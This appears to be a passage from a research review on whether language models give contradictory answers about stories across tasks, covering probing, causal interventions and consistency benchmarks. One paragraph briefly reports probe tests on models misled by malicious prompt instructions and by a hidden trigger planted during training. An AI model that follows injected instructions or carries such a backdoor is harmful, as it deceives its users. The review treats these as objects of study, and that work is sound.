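| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 72.7 / 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 26.7 / 26.2 |
| o4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.2 |

All three descriptions contain enough information to answer every question. GPT-4o made no mistakes when it could compare two given coordinates, but failed badly when it had to follow a chain. Stories often give locations in chains. For example, the letter is in the coat, and Tomas leaves the coat in the hall.

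These figures are error rates, although Lin and colleagues also call them inconsistency. A model that drew the whole map upside down would get every north–south question wrong without contradicting itself. GPT-4o did worse on the chain than guessing would, so many of its mistakes were probably systematic, and systematic mistakes can agree with each other. The table does show how much a model could have contradicted itself. GPT-4o's answers couldn't conflict when it had coordinates, because they were all correct, but it made enough mistakes with the chain that many of its answers could have conflicted. o4-mini's results suggest that models that reason at length can avoid most of the errors that make contradiction possible, at least on a small map.

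The results for the family tree were similar. The prompt stated ten relationships among 11 people, and the models had to work out the rest. GPT-4o was wrong 14% of the time and o4-mini 2%. Lin and colleagues mention one clear contradiction, in which DeepSeek-R1 made the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. A model can therefore give incompatible descriptions of a character even when the facts are in its prompt, though this example comes from a puzzle, not a story.

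A model can draw on both its training and the prompt when it works with a well-known novel or film. It might answer a question from the script but fill out a summary from memory, and the two could contradict each other if its memory is faulty or comes from a different adaptation. In that case, the studies of trained facts would apply more directly. *STAGE* suggests that memory plays a fairly small part in its questions about how films develop from scene to scene. The best average accuracy with retrieved scenes was 62.5%, and models' accuracy fell by 42 to 52 points without any of the screenplay. Changing character names and other identifying details made little difference. For questions like these, results about trained facts are a poor guide to how often models will contradict themselves.

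The closest evidence on stories compares a model with itself on a single task. Hamilton and colleagues found that models gave very different lists of where characters end up depending on whether they read a novel whole or by chapter, although the scoring exaggerated the difference. *STAGE* has models answer each question about a film five times. With the best retrieval method, GPT-5.5 was right at least once on 65.0% of questions, and its average accuracy was 62.5%. The 2.5-point gap means that it gave both right and wrong answers to between 3% and 12.5% of the questions.

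This variation arose without a change of task, so a test of linked tasks would have to find clearly more disagreement than this.

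## Whether contradictory answers reveal a contradictory internal representation

Under the fourth premise, a model that puts Mara's letter in the coat in one task and in the desk in another has no single, coherent picture of where the letter is. But at least three kinds of model could give that pair of answers:

- **Conflicting representations.** The model represents the letter as being in the coat and also as being in the desk. It uses one representation to answer the question and the other to write the summary.
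- **A sound representation, badly used.** The model represents the letter as being in the coat but goes wrong when it writes the summary, perhaps by copying the early sentence about the desk.
- **Answers composed on demand.** The model doesn't work out where the letter is until a task requires it. It then collects whatever seems relevant from the text, and the two tasks lead it to collect different sentences.

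The premise that contradictory answers reveal a contradictory internal representation is true if the model has conflicting representations of the story, but false if it has a sound representation and uses it badly. If the model composes its answers on demand, the premise is true only in the sense that the model has no lasting representation. The answers alone can't show which explanation is right, but each explanation predicts something different about the model's internals.

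| Explanation | What the model's internal state should show while it writes the faulty summary | What should happen if researchers alter the representation behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting representations | The letter is in the desk | The answer changes and the summary does not |
| A sound representation, badly used | The letter is in the coat | The answer changes, and so does the output of any other task that uses the representation properly |
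| Answers composed on demand | No location until the model is about to mention the letter | The answer changes, but the next task starts again from the text |

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*, from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. In the upper layers, the activations for "coat" may therefore reflect both the word itself and what the coat contains at that point in the story.

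A *probe* is a small program that predicts a fact from these numbers. To build one for the letter, researchers could write several hundred stories in which a letter ends up in different places, run the model on each, and save the activations *h* at the last token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(the letter is in the coat) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

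Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the probabilities match where the letter is in the training stories. If the probe also locates the letter correctly in new stories, the activations contain information about where it is.

A more powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's representations. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover the location of every object after each sentence of simple computer-generated stories about people carrying things from room to room. A linear probe like the one above was right 42% of the time. A more elaborate program reached 98.1%. It estimated where each person was and who held each object, carried these estimates from sentence to sentence, and applied the rule that a held object is wherever its holder is.

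Liu then gave the same program only the numbers for the words of the current sentence, taken before the language model had processed them, and the program scored 98.5%. The high score is therefore almost no evidence of whether the language model keeps track of objects, because the program could track them itself.

Even when a simple probe succeeds, the model may not use the information that the probe found. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about claims that models plan the events of a story in advance.

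Researchers can test what information a model uses by changing its activations and observing the output, a method called *causal intervention*. For example, they might run a model on Mara's story and on a version in which Tomas leaves the letter alone, then copy some activations from the second run into the first. If the model's answer changes to "the desk", those activations carried the location and the model relied on them. Researchers can also switch a component off by setting its output to zero. Because almost any damage makes a model worse, they need to compare the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen components. If the output doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component's information, because the model may hold the same information in another place.

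### The search for a situation model

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that probes could recover the current state of people and objects in a text from two early models, BART and T5. It also reported that changing the models' activations altered what they wrote in predictable ways. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), however, compared such probing results with what models predicted and concluded that the models were "either not capturing the world state or not using it".

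In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023), Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues looked for a situation model in ALBERT, another early model. They used pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available". The last word determines whether "he" is Paul or George, and understanding why requires knowing how phone calls work.

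The researchers swapped activations between the two sentences, one layer and one token at a time. In the lower layers, a swap at the last word was enough to reverse the model's choice. In the middle layers, swaps elsewhere began to affect the choice, including at the comma, and then swaps at the two names. When the researchers rewrote the sentences so that grammar alone gave the answer (only "they" fits "weren't"), information passed more directly from the verb to the pronoun. ALBERT seems to have done some extra processing on the sentences that required knowledge of the world.

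Yamakoshi and colleagues doubted that this was a genuine situation model. A model might choose a name because of a shallow association, just as "was tasty" suggests a pie rather than a boat, although a further analysis made this unlikely. They also pointed out that no reader can work out everything a sentence implies, so all must be "lazy" and infer only what the task requires, which is very little for a pronoun. ALBERT got both sentences right in only 31.5% of pairs, compared with 94.1% for people, and the main analysis covers only the pairs it got right.

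### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, compared six models' internal states with their judgments of the same stories. They took 18 pairs of short stories from research on human readers and wrote seven more pairs with help from Claude and feedback from psychologists. The two stories in each pair have the same opening, ending and target sentence, but in one of them an earlier passage conflicts with the target sentence.

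In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. In the other 10, an event doesn't fit the setting, as when Tim puts on old faded jeans for a formal restaurant.

The researchers used two internal measures. One was *perplexity*, which is higher the less probable a model finds a piece of text. For a target sentence of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(token | everything before it))

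All six models assigned the target sentence a lower probability, on average, when it conflicted with the story. For the original stories about traits, the average perplexity for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 6.3 to 11.7. The other measure was a linear probe that used the activations to classify a story as the coherent or incoherent version. The researchers tested the probe on stories it had not been trained on, both at the end of the target sentence and at the end of the story.

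They then asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the prompt.

| Model | Probe after the target sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Rating of coherent version | Rating of incoherent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.2 | 5.5 |
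| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Chance accuracy for the probe is 50%. Three of the models rated the two versions within a quarter of a point of each other, and asking them a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent didn't help. The models that reason in writing sometimes flagged harmless details. For example, Qwen3 8B described it as odd that a man called Bill did extra workouts before and after his walks.

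These results are consistent with the model having a sound representation but using it badly. The conflict evidently affected Qwen2.5 7B's activations, since a probe reading them just after the cheeseburger appears in the story could identify the incoherent version four times out of five. Yet the model gave both versions almost the same rating.

The case is weaker than the table suggests, though. The researchers chose where to apply the probe and trained it on labelled examples, while the models had to find the problem on their own and decide how much one odd sentence should lower the rating. The probe may also have detected surprise rather than contradiction. A vegetarian's cheeseburger is both surprising and contradictory, but a good plot twist is surprising without being contradictory. De Langis and colleagues raise this possibility and say their stories can't rule it out.

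The probes did worse at the end of the story, and it is also unclear what happens to the information by then. The models may have lost it, or it may have stayed with the target sentence, where they could still look it up. De Langis and colleagues support the idea that it was lost by noting that Llama 3.1 70B did best both on the probe at the end and on the ratings. But Qwen2.5 72B did equally well on that probe, and its ratings differed by only 0.7 points.

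Above all, the probe detects that something is wrong with the story, not what the model takes to be true of Mary. A model with two conflicting representations of her diet might produce the same signal. The study shows that a model can have relevant information and fail to use it, so the fourth premise can't be relied on as a general rule. But the study doesn't show that this failure is what happens when a summary contradicts an answer.

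### Correct facts behind wrong answers

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) describes a method for reading particular facts from a language model's activations. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method aims to recover the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

Earlier probes tested one complete statement at a time, such as whether a chest contains a key. Feng and colleagues instead use separate probes to find the names and the properties, and then work out which belong together. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that when a model links two items, part of their activations shares the same values. This makes it possible to match "nurse" with Greg, even though Laura is also in the text.

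Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, and the probes still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. The researchers then tested the probes in three situations where models give answers that don't fit the text: malicious instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger planted during training, and gender bias. The models answered incorrectly, but the statements the probes recovered still matched the text.

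This is better evidence than the Mary study that a model can have a sound representation but use it badly, because the probes recover the facts themselves. However, the probes can find only the kinds of fact on a fixed list, and the researchers chose situations known to mislead models. An ordinary request for a summary contains no malicious instruction. The facts in their example also stay the same, whereas the location of Mara's letter changes.

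### Working out the answer when the question comes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies facts that do change. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as to put a watch into Box 1 or move an apple from one box to another. The text ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, which the model has to complete by saying what is in the box.

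If a model kept a running record of where objects were, a probe at the last word should be able to find every object. For CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of each object mentioned were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. Probes that judged only whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The probes could therefore read the contents of that box at the last word, but mostly could not read where the other objects were. The researchers also looked for updated contents at the earlier instructions and didn't find them.

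The researchers then worked out that when the text says to remove an object, the model marks the object as removed without properly taking account of which box it was in. They predicted that if Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0, the model would tend to leave the pill out of Box 3 as well. CodeLlama did so in 56% of tests and the larger Llama 3.1 70B in 27%. When the researchers erased the mark, the model put the pill back in Box 3 in almost three quarters of these failures.

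Few studies of this kind predict a new error from a mechanism and then partly repair it, so this result is strong evidence that the model composes its answers on demand. It also suggests how a summary could contradict an answer. A question that mentions the letter gives the model something specific to look for, but a request for a summary does not, so the model may pick up the sentence about the desk and miss the one about the coat.

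These models answered without writing out any reasoning first, and the texts are lists of boxes rather than stories. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. A model that has the whole text in its prompt may not need a running record, because it can refer back to the text.

Tang and colleagues' result is compatible with the one from propositional probes. A model might store stated facts, such as Greg's job, with the words that state them, and work out the effects of changes only when it needs them.

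If models do compose answers on demand, it is misleading to say a contradiction reveals that they lack a lasting representation. CodeLlama had no readable map of the boxes even when it answered correctly. A model like this could answer the question about the letter correctly, write a correct summary, and still have no single representation of where the letter was. A contradiction would show only that the model collected the wrong sentences on one occasion.

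The explanation that the model holds conflicting representations has the least direct support. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva found that models use partly different components for the same fact in different formats. This fits the explanation, but it also fits a single shared representation with a separate last step for each format. To settle this for stories, researchers could read the letter's location from the same model's internal state while it answers the question and while it writes the summary. None of the studies discussed so far does this.

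### Switching off parts of a model

In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small changes to conversations and checked whether models' answers changed when they should. In one conversation, a speaker says that Noah didn't leave oranges in the garage, and in the altered version the speaker says he did. There are seven kinds of change, including swapping two objects and turning "all" into "some", and every question has a yes-or-no answer. On the conversations that the researchers altered by hand, GPT-3.5 answered correctly for 71% of both the originals and the altered versions, but it got a conversation and all its variants right only 43% of the time.

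The researchers attribute such failures to brittle world models, but a bias toward answering "no" could explain many of them. GPT-3.5 was right on 94% of the questions whose answer was "no" and on 53% of those whose answer was "yes". A model with this bias could represent the oranges correctly and still give the wrong answer.

The researchers also switched off part of one layer at a time in Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model. Accuracy fell when they did this to layers 2, 9 and 16, but rose for seven other layers. If a model does better after losing a component, it may already have had the right information, and the component may have interfered with its use. However, the researchers call a layer harmful if accuracy rises at all, so some of the seven may have been labelled harmful by chance. A layer could also count as harmful merely because it pushed the model towards "no".

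In October 2026, Liu, Joshi and colleagues reported in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* what happened when they switched off much smaller parts. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into many features, each ideally responding to a single kind of content. They looked for features that were more active the more story-like a text was, and found 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.1% of the total.

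With these features off, the model became worse at predicting text, especially story-like text, and its stories were less like stories. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of outputs blind, and in 78 pairs they preferred the output from the model that had lost the same number of random features. In one case, the team switched off only the features most closely tied to characters and their experiences, and when they asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the model wrote repair instructions.

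Turning off the full set of features also affected other tasks. Llama's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story fell 6.4 percentage points more than with random features off. The extra loss was 1.6 points on questions about personal blog posts and almost zero on science questions. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, showed a similar pattern. Writing a story, completing one and answering questions about one therefore seem to rely partly on the same components.

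But a model can use the same components in different tasks without using the same version of events. The features respond to how story-like a text is, and many of them seem to respond to punctuation. Nothing in the study suggests any of them represents where a character left a letter. The group of features that the researchers linked to world building did not affect world building specifically. When they switched this group off in Llama, its stories' scores fell more for the sequence of events (0.64 points on a five-point scale) than for world building (0.44).

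### Asking the model to write its world model down

A third method is to ask the model to write out its world model. For Mara's story, this could be a list of the people, objects and places, and of how each event changes them.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with decision problems instead of stories. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read descriptions of nine simple games and had to write a formal version of each, listing the players, the possible states, the actions, how likely each action was to lead to each state, and what the players could observe. Each model tried each game three times, producing 135 written world models.

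All but one passed a mechanical check of such things as whether the probabilities added up to 1. Only 28 exactly matched the structure of the researchers' own version. For partial matches, the researchers measured coverage, the share of the reference structure that a model reproduced, and precision, the share of the model's structure that the reference justified. They combined the two into an F1 score for structure instead of words, which averaged 0.37. Models added structure more often than they left it out. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the task had ruled out and produced a game with 101 states.

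Some of these mismatches are probably not errors. Average agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 across games and varied less across models. Djaffal and colleagues suspect that some games can reasonably be written down in several ways. A map of Mara's house could likewise treat the coat as a place or as an object that contains the letter.

The repeated attempts avoid this problem because they compare a model with itself. All three attempts had the same structure for only 15 of the 45 combinations of model and game, although the prompt was identical and the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness. If the models were copying out a finished world model, their attempts should have matched more often, so they were probably making many of the choices as they wrote.

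A written world model is useful because people can inspect it, but it is still an output. If a model writes there that the letter is in the coat, and its later summary leaves the letter in the desk, the tester has found another contradiction, and the same three explanations apply. The same is true of the knowledge graphs that *STAGE* has models build from screenplays.

### People contradict themselves too

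If contradictory answers showed that a language model had no coherent world model, they should show the same about people. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday situations. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People often chose "warmer", even though the soup wasn't on the stove.

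The researchers also reversed the question. They said that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, and asked whether the soup had been on the stove or the table. People usually got this right. Both versions depend on the fact that a stove doesn't heat what isn't on it, but people applied that fact only in the reversed version. This is close to the kind of inconsistency that linked tasks are meant to find.

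Overall, people were right 71% of the time, but irrelevant details greatly affected their accuracy. When coffee was on the table, 79% recognized that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. People were also better at judging whether Chicago was still north of Ali after he turned around than whether a painting was.

Carelessness doesn't explain all of the wrong answers. In a second group, the researchers repeated questions that people had got wrong. A wrong first answer raised the odds of a wrong second answer almost fourfold, and people gave reasons for their mistakes. Some may have assumed that nobody would mention the stove unless it was heating the stew, which would make "warmer" a sensible reading of an odd story.

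Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. To see how this works in models, they looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a question, such as north or south, and others mainly to its content, such as a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

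The models therefore had an abstract representation of the relation that contributed little to their humanlike answers. Psychologists similarly distinguish *competence*, what a person can work out, from *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. Someone who says that the painting is now south of Ali can usually see the mistake after a moment's thought, so the wrong answer doesn't show that they don't understand directions.

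The strongest models did better than people, with DeepSeek-R1 right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%. Studdiford and Lupyan didn't examine these models' internals, so they draw no firm conclusion about whether the better scores come from more abstract world models. They suggest that the language models may instead have learned to form abstractions that suit the task.

People who understand stoves still contradict themselves about soup, so contradictions alone don't show that someone lacks a coherent world model of kitchens. A critic who claims that people lack one too would need another reason.

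## Tests that score several answers about the same fact together

A tester can look for contradictions without knowing what causes them. The simplest method is to ask for the same fact more than once and score the answers as a group. A *joint score* gives credit only if every answer in the group is right, while an *agreement score* gives credit if the answers match, even if they are all wrong.

### Joint scores and agreement scores

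Suppose a model answers five questions about Mara's story and also writes a summary detailed enough to settle all five.

| Question | Story | Model's answer | Model's summary | Both right? | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the letter to? | Mara's sister | her sister | her sister | yes | yes |
| What does Mara go out to buy? | a stamp | a stamp | a stamp | yes | yes |
| What does Tomas come in to find? | a pen | a stamp | a stamp | no | yes |
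| Where is the letter at the end? | the coat | the coat | the desk | no | no |
| Where does Tomas leave his coat? | the hall | the kitchen | the bedroom | no | no |

The joint score is 40% and the agreement score is 60%. If each question has only one right answer, agreement can't be lower than the joint score, and the difference is the share of facts on which the model made the same mistake twice.

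The two scores can also move separately. Suppose a newer version of the model correctly answers that Tomas wants a pen, but its summary still has him looking for a stamp. The model has become more accurate, but its joint score is still 40% and its agreement has fallen from 60% to 40%.

### All-or-nothing credit in FANToM

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, used joint scores to test whether models keep track of who knows what. They had an older OpenAI model write 256 conversations in which people leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda's dog is a golden retriever. GPT-4 then helped to turn what Kailey missed into six types of question:

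- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (in the model's own words)
- The same question, with two options to choose from
- Who knows the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" (a list)
- Does David know the correct answer? (yes or no, for each person)
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? (a list)
- Does Sally know this? (yes or no, for each person)

The answers to all six questions depend on who was there when the dog's breed came up. For Mara's story, similar questions could be about who knows where the letter is.

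The joint score is the share of facts for which the model gets every type of question right:

joint score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ₁ × *c*ᵢ₂ × … × *c*ᵢ₆

*N* is the number of facts, and *c*ᵢₜ is 1 if the model is right on question type *t* about fact *i* and 0 otherwise. A single mistake therefore reduces the score for that fact to 0. A second version of the score leaves out the question that the model answers in its own words, so it can be compared with people's scores. The people answered 32 sets and skipped the yes-or-no questions, which would have repeated the lists.

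| | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-4, reasoning first | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, two options | 73% | 81% | 94% |
| List of who could answer | 38% | 51% | 91% |
| List of who knows the fact | 36% | 64% | 91% |
| Everything right, without the free-form question | 12% | 27% | 88% |

Including the free-form question lowered GPT-4's joint score to 8%, or 18% when it reasoned first.

Most of the drop from 73% to 12% comes from the difficulty of the lists rather than from inconsistency. For 28.6% of facts, GPT-4 correctly answered both types of question about who could answer, and for 29.0% it correctly answered both types about who knows the fact. If its mistakes on these and on the belief question had been independent, it would have got everything right for about 6% of facts (0.733 × 0.286 × 0.290). Its actual score was twice that, so its correct answers tended to fall on the same facts.

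The scores contain some evidence of contradiction. GPT-4 correctly listed who could answer for 37.8% of facts, but it got both the list and the yes-or-no questions right for only 28.6%. So for about 9% of facts, it gave a correct list but at least one yes-or-no reply that contradicted it.

Kim and colleagues also calculated an agreement score, which measures whether the model's replies about what each person in a conversation knew were consistent. GPT-4's replies were consistent for 66.8% of people, but it got all six types of question right for only 53.2%. So for 13.6% of people, its replies about what the person knew were consistent even though at least one of its six types of answer was wrong.

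Training on similar questions improved single answers more than whole sets of answers. After this training, the small model Flan-T5-XL scored 93% on the two-option belief question, about the same as people, but only 54% on the joint score.

Newer models do better on these tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compares models on several of them and finds the largest advantage for reasoning models on FANToM. It suggests that all-or-nothing scoring exposes inconsistency in the other models. That may be right, but joint scoring can also widen an ordinary gap in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time on each of five independent questions gets all five right 77% of the time, while a model that is right 80% of the time gets all five right only 33% of the time. The 15-point gap nearly triples, even though neither model is more inconsistent than its error rate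 implies.

The most recent scores, from *Jev-ToM* (October 2026), are less useful here because they average exact-match scores over several benchmarks, including FANToM. GPT-5.6 Luna reaches 71%, but this average doesn't show how often the model got every answer in a set right.

### Pairs of true and false claims in NoCha

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, applied joint scoring to whole novels. Their NoCha benchmark has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote most of the claims. Each pair has one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character, with wording as similar as possible. In an example on the NoCha website, the true claim is that a character called Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a key opens, and the false claim is that she can.

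The model reads the whole book with one claim at a time and decides whether the claim is true. The score is

pair accuracy = pairs with both claims judged correctly / pairs judged

Guessing would give a score of 25%. Other readers of the same books checked 152 claims and agreed with the labels on 148. In a sample of 121 pairs, 12% needed only one or two sentences of the book, 40% a longer passage, and 48% reasoning over the whole book.

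GPT-4o had the highest score, 55.8%. It judged 77.5% of true claims and 75.9% of false claims correctly. We can use these figures to work out how it treated all 617 pairs it judged.

| | Judged the false claim false | Judged the false claim true |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged the true claim true** | 344 pairs | 134 pairs |
| **Judged the true claim false** | 124 pairs | 15 pairs |

GPT-4o accepted both claims in 134 pairs, or 22%, which is a contradiction because the claims can't both be true. It rejected both in another 124 pairs, which is a contradiction only if one of the two has to be true. That is the case for Nusis and the portal, but if one claim said Mara's letter was in the desk and the other said it was in the bin, both could be false.

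GPT-4o's answers were consistent in the 15 pairs where it got both claims wrong, since it accepted one claim and rejected the other. Adding these to the 344 correct pairs gives an agreement score of 58.2%, slightly above the joint score.

GPT-4o gave both claims the same verdict in 258 pairs, compared with the roughly 221 expected if its mistakes on true and false claims had been independent. NoCha therefore differs from FANToM, where the joint score was higher than independent mistakes would produce. A likely reason is that the two claims look so alike that a model may give both the same verdict when it can't find the relevant detail in the book.

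Some models also give one verdict too often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 83.5% of false claims correctly but only 55.3% of true ones. By the same arithmetic, it rejected both claims in 398 of 937 pairs and accepted both in 134. On false claims alone, it would have ranked second among the commercial models, after Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its pair accuracy was 41%.

Models also gave reasons for their answers, and some of these reasons contradict each other. In one pair of claims about a murder mystery, a model judging the true claim correctly identified the author's hints about how the first victim dies. When it judged the false claim, it wrote that there were no such hints, even though the novel was in its prompt both times. But both prompts set the same task, so NoCha can't show whether a model's summary of a novel would match its answers.

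Newer models still score lower on pairs than on single claims, at least outside fiction. *SciTrue* (September 2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.5 on single claims and 69.9 on pairs. The single-claim score is an F1 score, but if accuracy was about the same, the lowest possible score on pairs would be 69%, with every mistake in a different pair. GPT-5.5 scored close to that minimum, so nearly all the pairs it failed would have contained only one mistake, as with GPT-4o on NoCha.

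*SciTrue* also shows why a tester should hide the pairing from the system. Its combined system scored 93.5% on pairs after the team added the rule that each pair has one true claim and one false one. This rule removes every contradiction of the kind NoCha is built to find, even if the models understand the source no better. An early run scored 99.4%, but the team then discovered that the file they had scored used the hidden pair labels.

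### Consistent and complete descriptions in WorldSense

Benchekroun, Dervishi and colleagues (2023), in *WorldSense*, tested models on about 90,000 short descriptions of three to five things in an order, such as objects in a row or people by height. A computer program wrote the problems so that no single part of a problem gave away the answer. There are three types:

- **Inference:** A box has a bag on its right and a table on its left. Is it true that the table is to the left of the bag?
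- **Consistency:** Someone gives a description with several such statements. Is it possible or impossible?
- **Completeness:** A mug and a chair are both to the right of a ball. Is the chair to the right of the mug, to the left of it, or is it impossible to decide?

A model that misses a contradiction in a description hasn't necessarily contradicted itself, as is also true in Yan and colleagues' test with web pages. A tester could adapt Mara's story by adding a sentence in which the letter never leaves the desk, then asking whether the story is possible. For a completeness question, the tester could ask whether Tomas reads the letter, which the story leaves open.

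Each type also has an easier control. For inference, the control lists the objects in order, so the model only has to read off the answer. For consistency, the control contains a contradiction between two statements the model can compare directly.

The program groups the problems so that each description appears with every possible right answer. For inference and consistency, each group has two problems, and the score is the average over the group. For completeness it has three, and the problem that is impossible to decide counts as much as the other two together:

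completeness score = (*k*₁ + *k*₂) / 4 + *u* / 2

Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ are each 1 if the model correctly answers that the description settles the matter, and *u* is 1 if it correctly answers that the description does not settle it. A model that always gave the same reply would score 50% on any type.

| GPT-4 (2023) | Control | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 90% | 76% |
| Consistency | 71% | 65% |
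| Completeness | 93% | 59% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 averaged 56% over all the problems, barely above chance.

Benchekroun and colleagues average the scores within each group instead of giving credit only when every answer is right, so their results don't show how often a model gets a whole group right. GPT-4 scored 65% on consistency, so it could have gotten both problems in a pair right anywhere from 30% to 65% of the time.

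Grouping the problems does let the researchers measure a model's preference for certain replies. They count each positive reply ("true", "possible" or a definite answer) as +1 and each negative one as −1, and average them. On the main completeness problems, GPT-4 scored 0.78. Together with its accuracy, this means that it gave a definite answer about 97% of the time when there was one, but recognised an undecidable question only about 20% of the time. Such a model would probably give a definite answer about whether Tomas read the letter, even though the story doesn't settle it.

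The models are from 2023, and newer ones are likely to do far better, as o4-mini's almost perfect results on Lin and colleagues' map suggest. Biased replies may be harder to eliminate. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (October 2026) pairs flawed problems with valid ones. On one group of 18 pairs, after a change of prompt, GPT-6-Luna flagged 13 valid problems instead of 3 but rejected only 11 flawed problems instead of 10. The numbers are small, but a test with only flawed problems would have shown almost none of this change.

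### Contrast sets for different tasks

FANToM, NoCha and WorldSense all use questions with short answers, which are easy to compare. A summary is harder to compare with an answer because it is much longer and may omit the fact in question. *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models* (Maharana, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for outputs that differ even more, such as a caption and a location in a picture. Maharana, Kamath and colleagues built it for models that work with both images and text and did not test it on stories.

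The method compares which version of a fact a model prefers in each task. Suppose a picture shows a computer keyboard. The researchers take a correct caption that mentions the keyboard and a question whose answer is "keyboard". They then change "keyboard" to "laptop" in both the caption and the answer, but leave the picture alone. Together, the original and changed versions form a *contrast set*. For each task, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two versions:

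*D* = log P(true version | input, task) − log P(changed version | input, task)

The model prefers the keyboard if *D* is positive and the laptop if *D* is negative. It is consistent if *D* has the same sign in both tasks. This score measures agreement between the tasks, so a model that prefers the laptop in both counts as consistent even though it is wrong.

Maharana and colleagues compared probabilities instead of reading what the models wrote, for two reasons. A caption and a region of a picture have no words in common to compare, and a model that wrote very short captions would avoid contradictions by mentioning almost nothing.

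Their benchmark has 4,789 contrast sets for 1,500 pictures. They compared captioning with answering questions about the picture, locating objects in it, and generating it from a caption. The figures below are for the change to each picture that is most likely to mislead a model.

| Consistency with captioning | Answering questions | Locating objects | Generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-IO (largest version) | 69% | 66% | 51% |
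| OFA (largest version) | 79% | 69% | 48% |

Random preferences between two versions would match half the time, so the results for generating images are no better than chance. Unified-IO answered 92% of the questions about pictures correctly, yet its preference when answering matched its preference when captioning only 69% of the time. The researchers also trained a smaller OFA model to rank the versions in the same order across tasks. This raised its consistency between captions and answers from 80.7% to 83.8% and hardly changed its accuracy. After the same amount of ordinary training, consistency was 81.1%.

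### A contrast set for Mara's letter

A tester could adapt the method to compare question answering with summarising as follows.

1. **Choose a fact that the story settles.** When Mara returns, the letter is in Tomas's coat.
2. **Write a correct output for each task.** The answer to "Where is the letter when Mara returns?" is "In his coat." The summary is "Mara leaves a letter in her desk and goes out for a stamp. Tomas comes in while she is away. The letter is in his coat when she returns."
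3. **Make the same change in both.** The answer becomes "In her desk", and the last sentence of the summary becomes "The letter is in her desk when she returns." Everything else stays the same, including the story.
4. **Measure the model's preference in each task.** The tester gives the model the story and the question, and records the probability of each answer. In a new conversation, the tester gives it the story and the request for a summary, and records the probability of each summary.
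5. **Compare the two preferences.** Suppose the model finds "In his coat" three times as probable as "In her desk", but finds the summary with the desk twice as probable as the one with the coat. Then *D* is log 3, or about 1.1, for the question and −log 2, or about −0.7, for the summary. The signs differ, so the model is inconsistent about this fact.
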